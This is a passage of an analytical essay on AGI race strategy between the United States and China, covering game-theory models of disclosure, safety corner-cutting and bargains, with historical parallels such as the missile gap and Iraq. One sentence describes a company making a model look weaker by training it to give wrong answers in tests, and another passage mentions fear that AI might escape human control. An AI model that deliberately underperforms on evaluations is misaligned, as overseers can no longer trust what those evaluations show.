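Restraint would not always have to be permanent, either. Patell and Guest note that a rival may expect to catch up, and would then need protection only until it did. If the two states were three and nine months from AGI, that would take six months. A deposit of chips that the United States could not recover until well after then might be enough, as long as its lead did not grow in the meantime.

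## Whether showing a lead discourages or provokes the rival

A laggard that has ruled out an attack still has to decide how hard to compete. If Washington proves that it is three months from AGI, Beijing might spend more on its own programme and skip safety tests to save time. Or it might decide that it cannot catch up, and spend the money on putting AI to use instead. Showing a lead has a *provoking effect* if the rival speeds up, and a *discouraging effect* if the rival slows down or gives up.

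### What extra effort would gain

A laggard's decision depends less on its chance of winning than on how much extra effort would improve that chance. Suppose a big push would cut the American lead by two months, and China's chance of reaching the AGI threshold first is

1 / (1 + e^(m × lead)),

where the lead is in months and *m* measures how much each month counts. With m = 0.5, cutting a two-month lead to zero raises China's chance from 27% to 50%, a gain of 23 points. Cutting six months to four raises it from 5% to 12%, a gain of seven points. Cutting 12 months to ten gains less than half a point. If winning is worth 100 to Beijing and the push costs 5, Beijing makes the push when it is two or six months behind, but not when it is 12 months behind.

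A disclosure therefore provokes a laggard if it makes the race look closer than the laggard had thought, and discourages it if the race looks less close. Suppose Washington proves that its lead is six months. If Beijing had thought it was 12 months behind and had given up, it now has a reason to try again. If it had thought it was two months behind, the gain from a push falls from 23 points to seven, which is less than the cost of 10, so Beijing would now drop the idea.

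*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models warnings that also reveal a laboratory's progress. In the model, news of an advance provokes a rival if the advance increases what the rival would gain by speeding up, which is the case while the rival can still catch up. If the lead is insurmountable, the advance reduces that gain and the news discourages the rival.

### Cutting corners on safety

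A provoked rival can also speed up by taking less care, which endangers everyone. The best-known model of this is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), and is described in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022). Each competitor starts with a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *y* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *x* − *y*. The competitor with the highest performance always wins and builds the technology, which works with probability *y* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *y*.

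Armstrong and his colleagues modeled competitors developing AI. Suppose there are two, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If each knows the other's capability, the leader can set its safety level equal to its lead and still win. A lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% risk. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third and the average risk is 67%. If neither competitor knew even its own capability, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk would be 50%. The researchers concluded that among sufficiently bitter rivals, the danger grows as competitors learn more about themselves and each other.

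Emery and colleagues think this conclusion depends on two extreme assumptions. The slightest advantage wins for certain, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In a later version of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax both. They model two states, each with a capability and a choice of safety level as before, but the state with the higher performance wins only with probability

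1 / (1 + e^(−m × performance gap)).

Here *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If one state's performance is 0.2 higher, it wins 55% of the time when *m* = 1 and 98% of the time when *m* = 20. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − η, and a disaster at 0, where η is the *enmity* between the two.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. Public information makes the race safer unless decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is low enough that luck can still determine the winner, a state that learns it is far ahead or far behind gains little by cutting back on safety, so it spends more on it. Only states that learn they are nearly level take bigger risks, whereas if capabilities are private, every state has to allow for the possibility that its rival is close.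 When decisiveness is high, nearly level races become so dangerous that public information increases the danger on average.

The race is more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, whatever the states know. Laggards tend to cut more corners on safety than leaders, and each state can leave some of the safety work to the other. A leader that provokes its rival may therefore win the race and still suffer a disaster caused by the rival's haste.

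It is hard to judge how decisive a race for AGI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology refines an existing one, and low decisiveness when developers have to search widely for an idea that works. AI development involves both refinement and search. Adding compute is fairly predictable, but Kaplan credits most recent progress to better algorithms, which are less predictable. Decisiveness is also lower when the two states are 36 and 42 months from AGI than when they are 3 and 9 months away, so public information is more likely to help in the first case. At 3 and 4 months, the states are nearly level, which is the most dangerous position in the model.

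Emery-Xu and colleagues report an earlier study by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a wider gap lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high. A laggard that can live with losing may relax once it is far behind, whereas one that dreads losing may take more risks to move faster. If Washington proved its lead, Beijing could respond either way, depending on how much its government dreads losing.

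The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, supports part of this argument. The Americans did not know how far Germany had got, and some of the scientists accepted dangers they would otherwise have wanted to study for longer. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. But better information does not always slow a programme down, and the Manhattan Project continued after it no longer depended on the fear that had started it. Emery and colleagues mention an observation by Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner, that the project went on taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

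### Announcing a breakthrough

A leader can announce one advance, without revealing everything it can do, and hope that the rival gives up. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. At each moment, each firm chooses an effort *e*, which produces breakthroughs at a rate *e* and costs ½ke², so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing how, but it cannot prove that it has not made one.

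Suppose first that the firms can see each other's progress. When its rival makes a breakthrough, a firm without one reduces its effort because it is now a step behind, while a firm that already has one works harder because the race is now even. With k = 1, a patent worth 1 and a discount rate of 0.2, the equations imply that a firm without a breakthrough cuts its effort from 0.34 to 0.24 when its rival pulls ahead. A firm with one raises its effort from 0.53 to 0.72 when its rival draws level.

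When progress is secret, a state that announces an advance does not know whether its rival has already made the same one. Washington might discourage Beijing by announcing an advance that no Chinese company had made. But if a Chinese company had secretly made it too, Beijing would learn from the announcement that the race was closer than Washington thought.

The announcer also gives up an informational advantage. Kocourek finds that once one firm has announced a breakthrough, the other never announces its own, since doing so would only make the first firm work harder. The silent firm can adjust its effort to its rival's true position, while the announcer has to guess the silent firm's position.

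Whether these drawbacks outweigh the discouraging effect depends on how hard the research is. Kocourek measures this difficulty by k × r / v, where *r* is the discount rate and *v* the value of the patent. If the ratio is above about 0.171, a firm announces its breakthrough at once, because research is slow enough that the rival probably has no breakthrough and will not have one soon. If it is below about 0.111, firms never announce, because each expects the other to catch up quickly. In between, each would prefer the other to announce first. Each holds back with some probability, and if neither has announced by a certain date, both stay silent for good.

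By these thresholds, silence is the better choice in a race to AGI. A larger prize lowers the ratio, and the prize here could be enormous. Chinese companies have also tended to match American models within months, and announcing a lead is unattractive when rivals catch up that quickly. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide their resources between developing a product directly and looking for a better technology. In that model, very large rewards for winning can lead a firm to hide what it has found.

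Two papers from 2026 extend this work. According to Ding, Kocourek and Kováč set out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Ding also describes a model by Shao, Wu and Zhang in which a rival that sees a milestone learns both that the lead has grown, which discourages it, and that the goal is feasible, which encourages it. Firms in the model disclose when the discouraging effect is stronger.

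News that a goal is achievable can quickly provoke a rival to pursue it. Ding recounts how OpenAI, by its own report, began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The rumours gave the company no method to copy, but they suggested that the problem could now be solved. Proof that the United States was three months from AGI could have the same effect on a Chinese government that had doubted whether present methods would ever produce it. The proof would remove that doubt without China having to fund the research, and Beijing could then commit money that it had been unwilling to risk.

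### Seeing a rival hold back

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed and each decide when to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that would ruin both. The size of that risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Both firms might therefore prefer to stop, unlike firms in a patent race, which want to finish first and have nothing to fear from the invention itself.

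If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the growth in its own profits, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the rival finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops loses ground while the danger continues, so it may prefer not to stop.

In the simplest case, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *a*, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *b*, disaster arrives at a rate *h*, and the firm discounts the future at a rate *r*. If the average delay is D, the firms may race forever when

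1/D < ra / (h − a + b).

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with r = 0.1, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and h = 1, which makes the right-hand side 1/15. If these are yearly rates, endless racing becomes possible only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. Even poor monitoring would then be good enough, but only because the example assumes extreme danger, with further development more likely than not to cause a disaster within a year.

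The calculation also assumes that each firm trusts the other to act sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever it sees. The firms can still agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. When news travels faster, a firm has more reason to stop first, because a sensible rival will respond sooner. But it also has more reason to break an agreement to stop together, since it can carry on briefly, check that the other has stopped and lose little by the delay.

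With the same numbers and a one-in-12 chance that the rival is sensible, an agreed stop can work if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. If it takes between seven and 28 months, both firms race to disaster. Below seven months, going first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring can therefore do harm before it does good, though in this example the harmful range disappears once the chance of a sensible rival exceeds about one in eight. Governments that trust each other more than that would not have this reason to prefer poor monitoring.

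Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, is closer to the situation of a leader and a laggard. Safety research advances at its own pace, slower than the firms' top speed, and the danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Firms can slow down and speed up again. They describe a stable pattern, which they call pacing, in which a visible lead can slow the leader but does not slow the laggard. The firm that is behind always develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader slows down to let it catch up if the danger is great enough. Once they are level, both keep to the pace of safety research.

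The leader slows down only if it expects the laggard to slow down after catching up. In one example, a leader facing a rival that will never slow down earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit if it holds back and 0.345 if it races from the start, so racing is slightly better. An American government that slowed down would similarly need to know what Beijing intended to do after catching up, which proof of the American lead would not show.

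Whether pacing can last depends on the danger, *h*. If *h* is below (1 − g)(a − b), firms always do better by racing. At high levels of danger, they can keep to a safe pace however late they learn of each other's progress. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if firms cannot hide new models for longer than T* before release. With a = 2, b = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the middle range runs from *h* = 0.5 to *h* = 1. T* is 0.09 units of time when *h* is 0.6 and 0.61 units, nearly seven times as long, when *h* is 0.9.

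For the United States and China, this is a reason to let outsiders see unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. Such access would help by ruling out a secret sprint, not by convincing the lagging state that it had lost.

### From firms to states

Emery-Xu and colleagues write about states, and Armstrong's competitors could be states or companies. The other models concern firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think both of theirs may extend to states. The results would carry over only if several things were true.

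In Kocourek's model, the loser gets nothing, so a firm that expects to lose saves money by reducing its effort. A state that finishes second still gets AGI, which would be valuable in itself and which the state might need to defend itself against the winner. Beijing would therefore have a strong reason to continue even if it had no hope of finishing first. A lead is probably less discouraging between states than between firms, unless the laggard believes the winner could stop it from ever finishing.

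Kocourek also assumes that a firm can prove a breakthrough without helping its rival copy it. That is easier with a drug trial than with an AI model, because evidence of how fast a company's research is moving may also reveal its methods. If the proof saves Beijing two months of work, it shortens the lead.

The models of shared danger apply only if both sides fear the same disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, each firm knows that a disaster would end both firms' profits. Beijing would have a reason to match American restraint if it thought AI might escape human control, but if it mainly feared American dominance, it would see an American pause as a chance to catch up.

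In each model, too, a single decision-maker both receives the news and decides how much effort to make. But the American government does not set the pace of American companies, and Chinese companies respond to their investors and customers as well as to officials. A disclosure that reassured the leadership in Beijing might still spur a company in Hangzhou to work faster. States also have more money than firms, so a provoked government could speed up more than the models of firms suggest.

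### When showing a lead pays

Some of the disagreement over the value of information comes from differences in what the players learn. In Kocourek's race they learn each other's position. In Shao, Wu and Zhang's they also learn whether the goal is within reach, and in *Racing to Ruin* they learn whether a rival has stopped. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti consider firms that each have a separate clue about whether a risky project is worth the investment. If the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, publishing their clues doesn't change their total welfare, because competition uses up the gains either way. If some firms disclose more than others, a policy that pushes them all to disclose more can backfire.

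The models also differ in how much a small lead determines who wins, which explains most of the difference between Armstrong's pessimism and Emery-Xu and colleagues' qualified optimism. A government deciding whether to disclose should therefore ask what its rival would learn and how much time is left for luck to change the result.

If Washington is 36 months from AGI and Beijing is 42, showing the lead would probably neither discourage Beijing much nor provoke it much. If decisiveness in the first formula falls from 0.5 to 0.1 to allow for three years of surprises, a push that cuts the lead by two months gains Beijing about five points when it is six months behind and about four when it is 12 months behind, so it has nearly the same reason to compete in both cases. Washington could therefore disclose its distance for other reasons, such as calming fears of an imminent breakthrough.

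If the leader is 3 months from AGI and Beijing is 4, revealing the lead would probably intensify the race. Beijing would learn that one good month could change the outcome, and both sides would have reason to cut corners. If a leader in that position is holding back, it has more to gain from showing its restraint than its lead.

Showing a lead is most likely to discourage Beijing when Washington is three months from AGI and Beijing is nine months away, or better still 15. Even then, the proof has to show a wider lead than Beijing expected. Public models already suggest a gap of six to nine months, so Beijing would learn little from proof of a six-month lead. It would learn more from evidence that Washington's unreleased models were a further six months ahead. Washington would do better to prove the size of its lead than to announce the milestone behind it, because the announcement would also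 show Beijing that AGI was feasible and perhaps which approach to pursue.

But a laggard that gives up on catching up may still not accept the result. Proof of an American lead that persuades Beijing to stop racing could also push it to the point where it considers sabotage. Washington would have a better chance of preventing both racing and sabotage if coming second still left Beijing with something worth having, such as a guaranteed share of the technology.

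## Why a laggard hides how far behind it is

A state that is losing the race to AGI can still threaten the leader, because it might catch up or its haste might cause an accident that harms both countries. The leader would make some concessions to remove that threat, so the threat is the laggard's best source of leverage. That leverage shrinks as the gap grows. If Washington fears that Beijing is only two months behind and Beijing proves that it is nine months behind, Washington has less reason to offer it anything.

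### A bargain to leave the race

Stafford and Trager (2022) ask in *The IAEA Solution* when a leader would share technology with a laggard that agrees to stop racing. In their model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. In each period, a state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν and causes a failure, such as an accident, with probability φ. A failure lowers both states' payoffs by λ. At the end of each period, the leader can give some of its knowledge to the laggard.

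Each discovery is worth α per period. A state gets all of α if only it has the discovery, and half if both states have it. Neither state knows how many discoveries it needs to reach "transformative AI", which corresponds to the AGI threshold. Each new discovery by the state in front has a probability θ of being the last one needed. The state that gets there first gains τ in every later period, and the other state loses κ.

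Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends for good and both states race. While the bargain lasts, the leader is certain to reach the threshold first, and the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting.

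Stafford and Trager work through a case with ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1, κ = 4 and an expected failure cost (λφ) of 0.25. The deal is possible at only one gap. The same numbers give the laggard's chances of winning, shown below, if both states race to the end.

| Laggard's gap | Its chance of winning a race | What happens to the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | The laggard refuses |
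| 2 discoveries | 24% | Both accept |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | The leader refuses |
| 10 discoveries | 1% | The leader refuses |

A laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is three discoveries, the leader would rather race, because it will probably win without giving anything away. Both states prefer not to race only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

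The two states in the model know the gap exactly. If the leader instead believed the gap was two discoveries when it was really three, the laggard could get a deal by keeping quiet and would lose it by proving the truth. If each period were a month, a discovery would take two and a half months on average, so the deal would work at a gap of about five months and fail at about seven and a half. These durations depend entirely on the numbers chosen, but they illustrate how the laggard could lose a deal through a disclosure that moves the leader's estimate by a few months.

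The Goldilocks effect arises when the stakes at the threshold are high and ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough that a laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. If κ falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer one because losing would no longer hurt it enough. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard gives up by itself, so the leader doesn't have to pay it to stop.

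A laggard with almost no chance of winning keeps its leverage only when failures would be harmful enough that the leader shares technology to prevent the laggard's accidents. Such a laggard loses little by being honest about how far behind it is. Chinese companies earn money from AI and would probably keep developing it however far behind they were, so China's leverage would depend largely on how much Washington fears a Chinese accident. If Washington mainly fears losing the race, proof of a long gap would make it less willing to share technology.

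### Why the leader would share knowledge and not money

Paying the laggard to stop racing often fails where sharing technology works. Once the laggard stops, the gap widens until it can no longer race effectively and the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

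The model suggests that the two states could make a deal without complete openness, even if monitoring is poor. In one version, the laggard can research in secret, but it may still prefer to comply if the threshold is far off or failures are damaging. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. Both results hold only for some parameter values.

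Stafford and Trager cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected that the treaty would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. According to a 1958 American estimate, several of them could build a bomb within a decade, so their objections carried weight. The final treaty of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

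Stafford and Trager report that the historian Dane Swango rejects the idea that this was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up the bomb, and that it shared nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential in winning over the states without weapons. Security guarantees also mattered, which makes the treaty a weaker guide to AI. Many states that gave up the bomb had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, but China has nobody to protect it from the United States.

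Sharing would also end when the leader reached the threshold, because the leader keeps the discovery that takes it over, and the laggard then incurs κ in every later period. Beijing would be giving up AGI in return for help that stopped when it most needed protection. It would at least get three years of shared technology if the threshold were three years away, but very little if it were three months away, and it would still face the commitment problem, because nothing would bind Washington once it had AGI.

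### Other costs of candour

Weakness in AI could hurt Beijing in disputes unrelated to AI. If American officials thought China would soon have AI as good as their own, they might settle a trade dispute quickly. If they knew China was far behind, they could wait for their position to improve or threaten to use their advantage.

A laggard's disclosure would also reach its allies and customers. In a Cold War State Department memorandum, *U.S. Public Position on our Defense Capability*, an American official argued that it was important for "enemies, allies and neutrals" abroad to think the United States strong, and worried that many foreign opinion leaders thought it was behind. A government choosing today between American and Chinese AI for its hospitals or its army would also care whether its supplier was behind, since it would depend on that supplier for years. Investors who learned that a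 Chinese company was behind might move their money to its American rivals.

Candour from Beijing could also show Washington that American export controls on chips were working. Suppose the controls cost American companies 10 in lost sales and Washington values each extra month of lead at 3. Washington would then do better to drop controls that add two months, which are worth 6, but would keep controls that add five, which are worth 15. Beijing therefore has a reason to make the controls look useless. An admission that Chinese companies were short of chips would come close to proving that the controls worked. A measured gap would be weaker evidence, because China might be behind for other reasons. But looking strong is risky, because Washington might respond to a narrow gap by tightening the controls.

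Inspectors sent to confirm how far behind a state is may learn exactly where it is weak. Information that reassures a rival can also help it gain an advantage, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) call the *transparency–security trade-off* in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed to verify arms limits because it feared they would expose weaknesses in its forces. France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could count by spying.

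### What a laggard could gain

Being far behind can also protect a state. Stronger states have attacked weaker ones to stop them from catching up, and a leader might do the same in AI. Proof that China was still 36 months from the AGI threshold would remove most of the reason to attack.

A laggard that reveals how far behind it is might also slow the leader down. Suppose Washington wants to stay at least a month ahead and thinks China could be anywhere from two to nine months behind. It can pause for only one month to test a dangerous system without risking that lead. If Beijing proves that the gap is nine months, Washington can pause for eight and still be a month ahead. Beijing would benefit from that caution, because an American accident could harm China too. But Beijing could not make Washington spend the extra time on safety.

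Yet the same pause would give China eight months to catch up. A state secretly two months behind would therefore have a strong motive to claim it was nine months behind, and American officials would know this.

### Why a claim to be weak is hard to believe

China has deceived the United States in this way before. In the autumn of 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea, Washington saw few signs that China was preparing to intervene and concluded that the risk was small. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) recounts that in late November American commanders estimated that they faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 into the country. The soldiers marched through the mountains and hid from aircraft by day, and their attack shattered the American offensive.

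If China had shown its army openly, it might have persuaded the Americans to stop. But if they had kept coming, they would have been ready for the Chinese army, and their aircraft could have destroyed much of it before it fought. Slantchev models this choice. A state that may be strong or weak demands a share of something in dispute. Its rival can accept the demand or fight, and it can mobilise more forces before fighting. Mobilising uses resources, so it is worthwhile only against a strong opponent.

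Let *w* be the amount by which mobilising reduces a weak state's chance of victory, *s* the amount by which it reduces a strong state's, and *k* its cost. The rival mobilises if it thinks the probability that it faces a strong state is above

(k − w) / (s − w).

Suppose a weak state would win 30% of the time against an unprepared rival and 25% against a prepared one, while a strong state would win 70% and 40% of the time. If mobilising costs 10% of the prize, the rival prepares when it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its opponent is strong. If war also costs each side 20% of the prize, the strong state in the model has two equally good choices. It can demand 70% of the prize, with a 24% risk of war against a prepared rival, or demand 58%, as a weak state would, and be sure of getting it.

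If the rival initially thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state makes the smaller demand a quarter of the time. The rival knows this, so when it sees the smaller demand, it still thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the state is strong. A weak state therefore cannot fully convince its rival that it is weak just by behaving as weak states do. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) likewise finds that states determined to fight sometimes imitate less determined ones to catch the other side unprepared.

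A strong state feigns weakness less often when surprise gives it a larger advantage. If its chance of beating an unprepared rival rises from 70% to 75%, it feigns weakness only a fifth of the time, because the rival prepares on weaker evidence. Similarly, a leader that greatly feared a hidden Chinese programme would speed up as a precaution, so Beijing would gain less by hiding one.

In AI it is much easier to prove strength than weakness. A company can prove that its model solves a hard problem by letting the other side watch, and a company with a worse model cannot copy the demonstration. But a company with an excellent model can appear weaker by submitting an old one for testing or training the new one to give wrong answers. To prove that China was nine months behind, Beijing would have to show that no Chinese company had a better model it had not released. That might mean opening dozens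 of companies to inspection, with the risks that Coe and Vaynman describe. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) want the two countries to trust each other more, but it would be reasonable for the United States to distrust a Chinese claim to be behind.

### The Soviet missile bluff

The Soviet Union pretended to be ahead in missiles. In August 1957 it announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Both achievements were real, but the missile was too unwieldy to be a practical weapon. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. That November he said that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a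 year.

American intelligence agencies had little to check this against. The CIA study by Bird and Bird, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, compares the forecast they agreed on in February 1960 with the launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main US forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
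| US Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

Other counts of the Soviet force differ slightly. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts two missiles deployed by the end of 1960, while Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, gives the true number as four. The United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

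Khrushchev's son asked him at the time why he exaggerated. According to the Arms Control Association, he replied that the number of missiles wasn't so important: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power." *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) examines the difference between what Soviet leaders threatened to do and what they could do. The bluff let Khrushchev press the West over Berlin without first paying for the weapons.

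It also had a lot of help from Americans. The Air Force, which would get a share of any new money for missiles, gave the highest estimates. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the missile gap against the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 election. In 1959, CIA analysts accepted as fact that mass production of Soviet missiles had begun. Much of the confusion came from comparing the missiles that the Soviet Union could build with those that the United States planned to build. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, did not present Congress with a forecast of what the Soviet Union probably would do until January 1960.

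But frightening the leader made it work harder. According to Bird and Bird, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. Those successes were real and would have caused alarm even without Khrushchev's bluff, but the bluff still encouraged a richer country to race when he had very few missiles.

American analysts then had to prove that no large missile force was hidden somewhere in the Soviet Union. Anyone checking a laggard's distance from AGI would face a similar problem of proving a negative. Spy planes could photograph only part of the country. The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. As more photographs arrived that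 summer, analysts found that suspected launch sites were something else or were barely under construction, and in September they cut their estimates sharply.

### The leader exposes the bluff

Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, recalled in an interview with the broadcaster WGBH that officials had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters, which embarrassed the White House. The administration then began to publicise this deliberately. Gilpatric gave the most important speech, which Kennedy and the State Department had approved, on 21 October in Hot Springs, Virginia.

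Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts from Gilpatric's speech. Gilpatric said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. Even after a surprise attack, it could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He contrasted Soviet "bluster and threats of rocket attacks" with what he called the hard facts of American nuclear superiority. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, he said one purpose of the speech was to influence the Soviet Union over access to Berlin. The United States had announced Khrushchev's weakness in the middle of a crisis, so he lost control of when and how the world learned of it.

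A year later, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Historians disagree about whether the speech helped cause this. Some think that once Khrushchev's bluff had failed, he wanted a quick way to threaten American cities, and that shorter-range missiles in Cuba offered one. Others put more weight on his wish to protect Cuba after the American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, or on his resentment of American missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev later said he had wanted both to protect Cuba and to even up the balance of power.

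Gilpatric, who had an obvious interest in the question, said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he did not regard the missiles as a major strategic move, but as an important tactical step that would complicate American efforts in NATO and Berlin. The speech is unlikely to have been the whole cause, because Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. But he and everyone else learned from it that Washington knew too. A leading state that finds a laggard weaker than it pretended to be might therefore do better to say so in private.

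China is much less able to bluff about AI than Khrushchev was about missiles, because anyone can test its public models, and testers have repeatedly found them months behind. But satellites can't photograph a better algorithm as they can a missile site, so Washington may never get evidence about hidden Chinese research as good as its evidence about Soviet missiles in 1961. A state's distance from AGI is also harder to judge than the number of missiles that existed in 1961, because it is a forecast that even the state's own researchers may get wrong.

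### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but not by the end of the decade. Its leader, Saddam Hussein, nevertheless left the matter in doubt. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, cite research showing that when he told his inner circle the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt. He thought removing it would encourage his enemies to attack.

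The 2004 Duelfer report, named after Charles Duelfer, who led the search for weapons after the American invasion of Iraq, identified Iran as the main enemy Saddam Hussein had in mind. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988. Saddam wanted to satisfy the United Nations enough to end its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons. These aims conflicted because he could not convince the inspectors that he had disarmed without Iran finding out.

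*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this kind of problem with a country that faces two adversaries. One would attack if the country were weak, and the other would attack if it were becoming strong. Under some conditions, the country does best to keep both unsure of its strength. Whether it can do so safely depends on how aggressive the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

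Coe and Vaynman instead find that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. Both this fear and the wish to deter Iran could have motivated Iraq. In either case, Iraq refused to be fully open although it had no weapons to hide, and the remaining doubt contributed to the war of 2003.

Baliga and Sjöström ask why refusing inspectors does not reveal that a state is unarmed. An armed state could show its weapons to deter an attack, which would seem to leave only unarmed states with a reason to refuse. In their model, a small state can pay to develop weapons, and a big state decides whether to attack it. The big state's leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who always does; or an opportunist, who attacks the small state if it is unarmed but would rather not fight it if it is armed.

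The big state also thinks there is a small chance that the other government is "crazy", meaning that it might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists. If a government unexpectedly revealed its weapons, the big state might conclude that it was crazy and attack. An armed government may therefore keep quiet too, so the big state can no longer conclude from silence that a government is weak.

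Doubt can then take the place of weapons. If the small state's capabilities are always public, opportunists attack whenever it is unarmed, so it always tries to arm itself. If they are secret, an unarmed state already has some protection and may decide not to pay for a weapons programme. When that programme is costly enough, the chance of an attack settles at

cost of the programme / (chance that it works × value of the weapons in a war).

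If the programme costs 7, works half the time and produces weapons worth 40 to the small state in a war, the chance of attack is 35%. The state would not arm if the risk were lower and would always arm if it were higher.

Secrecy also leads some of the more aggressive opportunists to attack an armed state when proof of its weapons would have deterred them. And doubt is of little use against an opponent that would attack because a state might be armed. Iraq's ambiguity may have helped to deter Iran, but it also alarmed a much stronger country that feared the weapons themselves.

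The model suggests that forcing a laggard in AI to reveal its distance from AGI could make it race harder. If Beijing gains some leverage from American doubts about how close it is, disclosure would remove that leverage, and Beijing would have to regain it through research. The effect is probably smaller than in the model, because Chinese companies would develop AI anyway to make money.

In other ways Iraq is a poor match. China has nuclear weapons, so it does not need to keep others unsure about its AI to deter an invasion, and Iraq was not in a race with the United States. But China's leaders would share Saddam's trouble in speaking to several audiences at once. An admission that China is behind, meant to calm Washington, would also reach Japan, Taiwan, foreign customers and the shareholders of every Chinese AI company.

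### How Chinese and Americans describe the gap

Chinese officials admit that China is behind in AI but do not say by how much. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders that China must recognise its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. State media prefer to stress progress, and companies choose flattering comparisons, as DeepSeek did when it reported a much shorter lag than CAISI found.

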